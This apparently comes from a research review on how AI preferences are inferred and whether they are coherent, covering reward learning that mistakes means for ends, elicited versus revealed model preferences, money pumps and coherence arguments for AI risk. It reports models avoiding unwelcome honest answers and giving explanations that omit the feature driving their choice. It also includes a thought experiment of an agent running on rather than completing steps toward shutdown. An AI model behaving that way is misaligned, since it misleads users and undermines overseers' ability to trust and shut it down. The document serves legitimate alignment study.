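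A more practical reply is that observers often have evidence besides behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically, but the situations inside them differ and will probably lead to different behaviour later. With a trained agent, researchers can examine the network and the training data, as Mini and colleagues did when they found channels that tracked the cheese's location.

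Such evidence can rule out some mechanisms, but someone must still decide which mechanisms count as preferences and which as errors. All the explanations predict the same choices, so this decision matters little for predicting the agent. But it is very important for a program that acts on someone's behalf, because it determines whether the program should serve donuts or salad.

### When means become ends

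A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A program that confuses the two has mistaken a means for an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can turn out, using an environment with three states:

| State | True reward per step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
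| Common state | 0 | The agent can try to leave, and succeeds with probability ε per step |
| Means | −1 | The agent can stay or move on to the goal |
| Goal | M | The agent returns to the common state |

When ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on needs about 102 steps per round, 100 of them in the common state, and collects a reward of 100 − 1 = 99. Its average reward is 0.97 per step, which is the best possible.

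Now suppose the learned reward function gives the means 5 instead of −1. Going round seems to earn 105/102, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the means seems to earn 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any learned reward above 0.99 for the means has the same effect, even though 0.99 is only about 1% of the reward for the goal.

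Reward learning can produce such errors because people's comparisons reflect what they expect to happen next. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a short sequence by its rewards plus the value of the state it ends in, whereas the usual reward-learning method assumes that they add up only the rewards. When people compare single steps from the same state, the usual method therefore learns the value function and treats it as the reward. If the common state has a value of 0, future rewards make the means worth 97.1 and the goal 99.0, so the means looks almost as good as the goal.

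A much smaller mistake is enough to cause the same problem. If the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% value, staying at the means seems to earn 1.9 per step, while going round seems to earn only 1.0. The agent's choices are perfectly consistent, so no test of coherence would detect the problem.

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when the agent cannot visit the rewarding goal often but can easily repeat a low-reward step that leads there. In an earlier experiment they cite, an agent trained with a learned reward on the game *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key. They also imagine an AI therapist that keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and never moves on to the longer periods needed for a cure. An agent rewarded for steps towards shutting down could likewise keep running so that it can repeat those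 steps.

Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect that real learned rewards will rarely be exact mixtures of reward and value. The therapist and shutdown cases are thought experiments. The practical lesson is that a learned reward can fit people's choices well and still be unsafe to maximise.

### Do elicited preferences predict conduct?

An observer can ask language models for their preferences directly, but the answers may not predict what the models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

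They then used the outcomes as incentives. Each model wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries, one from each version, without seeing the outcomes, and read each pair in both orders.

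If the utilities worked as incentives, the versions written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. Zhou and Ackerman also tested other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could vary their quality and that the judges could detect it:

| First version compared with second | First version's win rate, without ties | Clear improvement (of 28 model–task combinations) |
|---|---|---|
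| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea for effort, no plea | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | – |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. Larger gaps in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The 95% confidence interval for the first win rate runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect remains possible.

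Some other explanations for this result are hard to sustain, because the plea for effort shows that the models could do better, and the harmful outcomes show that they did not ignore what the sponsor would fund. But the models may have learned in training to avoid helping with harm, without treating good outcomes as prizes. They may also have doubted that the sponsor existed.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. Their evidence supports this for effort on writing tasks, but an agent can also act on a preference by choosing one action over another. They cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

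In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to start the task it chose. One experiment used shorter and longer versions of the same task, another used questions like those on the website Quora, and a third used professional work from 44 occupations.

The models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones of similar length. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The average effect was 310 Elo points, which means that the model picks the more comfortable of two otherwise equal questions 86% of the time. An assistant that can choose its own work might therefore neglect the questions where honesty matters most.

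Among the types of question, the models most preferred "leisure" questions, which Wang and colleagues had created from what models write when they can choose any subject. These questions were synthetic, while the others came from people. The researchers also found that models prefer well-written questions, so style may explain part of the result. They suggest that many of the preferences are by-products that nobody trained for, but they could not test where the preferences came from because they had no pretrained versions of the models to compare.

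More capable models had fewer cyclic preferences over the questions (correlation −0.67). Excluding the models that strongly favoured one position changed the correlation to −0.60. For the professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues argue that a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position or from conflicting preferences. The cause still matters to a developer, because averaging over both orders of the options cannot resolve conflicting preferences.

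In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with the choices they make in specific scenarios. They asked each model to endorse or reject a principle in ten different wordings, then measured how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. A model that endorses a principle 90% of the time but follows it 53% of the time has a deviation of 0.37. The mean deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the questions about general principles.

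Gu and colleagues call the scenario answers revealed preferences, but Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios were hypothetical and the models faced no consequences. In this report's terms, both sets of answers are stated preferences, so the study compares general statements with specific ones. Some deviations are not contradictions. For example, GPT agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five but would not swerve a car into two people to save five, a case the principle does not cover.

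In a more troubling example, GPT chose the more attractive partner when it answered as Peter and the richer one when it answered as Kate, although the partners' looks and incomes were the same in both cases. It attributed Kate's choice to compatibility and did not mention gender. A model's explanation may therefore omit the feature that changed its choice.

### How a money pump works

Inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money even if each of its choices looks good at the time. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange any option for one it prefers. It starts with C and $100. It pays a trader $1 to exchange C for B, $1 to exchange B for A, and $1 to exchange A for C. The agent then has C again but only $97, and after 33 such rounds it has $1 left.

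An agent that discounts hyperbolically can lose money in a similar way, even if its preferences at any one moment contain no cycle. In the earlier example, it values 50 in ten days at 4.5 and 100 in thirteen days at 7.1. If it owns the claim to the 50, it will pay 1 to exchange it for the claim to the 100. Ten days later, the 50 is worth 50 and the 100 only 25, so it will pay 1 to change back. It ends up with its original claim and has paid 2.

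The cyclic pump works only if the trader knows which trades to offer and the agent prefers each new option strongly enough to pay for it, keeps the same preferences throughout, and judges each trade separately. Looking ahead can protect the agent. Suppose it starts with C and knows that the trader will offer B, then A, then C again, once each, and will leave after any refusal. Once it has B, it can foresee that if it accepted A, it would then swap A for C and would have paid $3 to end up where it started. It therefore refuses A and keeps B, which it prefers to C and which cost it only $1.

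Losing money in this way does not prove that an agent has cyclic preferences. A softmax agent that values A, B and C equally, with a temperature of $1, will pay $1 to swap one for another 27% of the time. A trader who keeps offering swaps will eventually take the agent's money, even though its underlying values are consistent.

The agent may also care about the trades themselves. Grace describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited the traveller, who wanted to spend time in Paris. She also imagines an assistant that offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for extra morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered. This looks like a mistake, but an observer could always claim that the assistant wanted exactly that sequence of purchases.

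### Does training remove inconsistency?

Some researchers have used the disadvantages of incoherent preferences to argue that advanced AI will be dangerous. In Grace's reconstruction, an agent does best by its own standards if it maximises the expected value of one consistent utility function. On this argument, advanced systems will therefore tend to pursue goals, and a highly capable system with the wrong goals is a serious risk.

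Grace reports Rohin Shah's objection that coherence alone does not imply that a system will pursue goals in any ordinary sense. Even a creature that only twitches on the ground maximises some utility function, just as every policy is optimal for some reward function. On this view, developers might build a capable, coherent system that does not pursue dangerous goals, so the case for danger has to rest on something other than coherence, such as how they train the system.

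Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. An observer may be able to describe an agent as coherent even though the mechanisms inside it conflict. The agent may then have a reason to change itself, its designers may correct it, or more coherent competitors may replace it. For example, an agent that trades a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to develop a taste for an elaborate sequence of trades. With a settled rate, it would waste less and pursue much the same aims more effectively. Grace therefore expects this pressure to make agents more goal-directed on average, and so at least slightly more dangerous.

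She acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. In the Allais paradox, a pair of questions about lotteries, people still make choices that no expected-utility function can explain. The argument also may not apply to systems that have nothing like preferences inside them.

Reinforcement learning discourages inconsistent preferences only when they reduce reward. Switching between equally good actions does not reduce reward, and neither does misranking options that never appear together in training. Standard GRPO does not penalise position effects in themselves, but developers can add a penalty, as Zheng and colleagues did. Further training should therefore remove inconsistencies that reduce reward during training, but others may remain and become apparent in deployment.

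If Grace is right, developers should not rely on inconsistency to keep a system harmless, since later versions may pursue similar aims more efficiently. Greater coherence would make such systems easier to predict without improving their goals.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, use "coherence" differently, to mean a good fit between an agent and its environment. They propose it as a basic principle alongside reward. They consider environments in which the agent's current observation does not contain everything it needs to know, so it may have to organise its surroundings, as a person does by writing an address in a notebook. They argue that such actions can lead to more reward, but that maximising reward does not explain them well or teach them reliably.

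They propose using complex numbers for the features of the environment and for the agent's weights. A feature φ and a weight w each have a size and an angle θ, and their product is

w*φ = |w||φ| [cos(θ_φ − θ_w) + i sin(θ_φ − θ_w)]

Here w* is the complex conjugate of w, which reverses the sign of its angle. If both sizes are 1 and the angles differ by 60 degrees, the real part is 0.5 and the imaginary part has a size of 0.87. When the angles match, the real part rises to 1 and the imaginary part falls to 0. The real part represents value and the imaginary part unresolved confusion. An agent can therefore gain value by improving its fit with the environment, without receiving more reward.

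Harutyunyan and colleagues present no algorithm or experiments. An agent that fits its environment well in this sense could still have cyclic preferences. They note that complex numbers have no natural order, so an agent that uses them needs a new way to pick the best action. Their idea could still help when preferences seem inconsistent because the agent cannot see a deadline, if the agent learned to track time by marking each step.

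Harutyunyan and colleagues do not discuss safety, but if they are right, a reward function would not fully describe what drives an agent, even if an observer recovered it exactly. Testing the agent without its notes and tools could also misrepresent its preferences, because its choices would depend partly on what it had written down.
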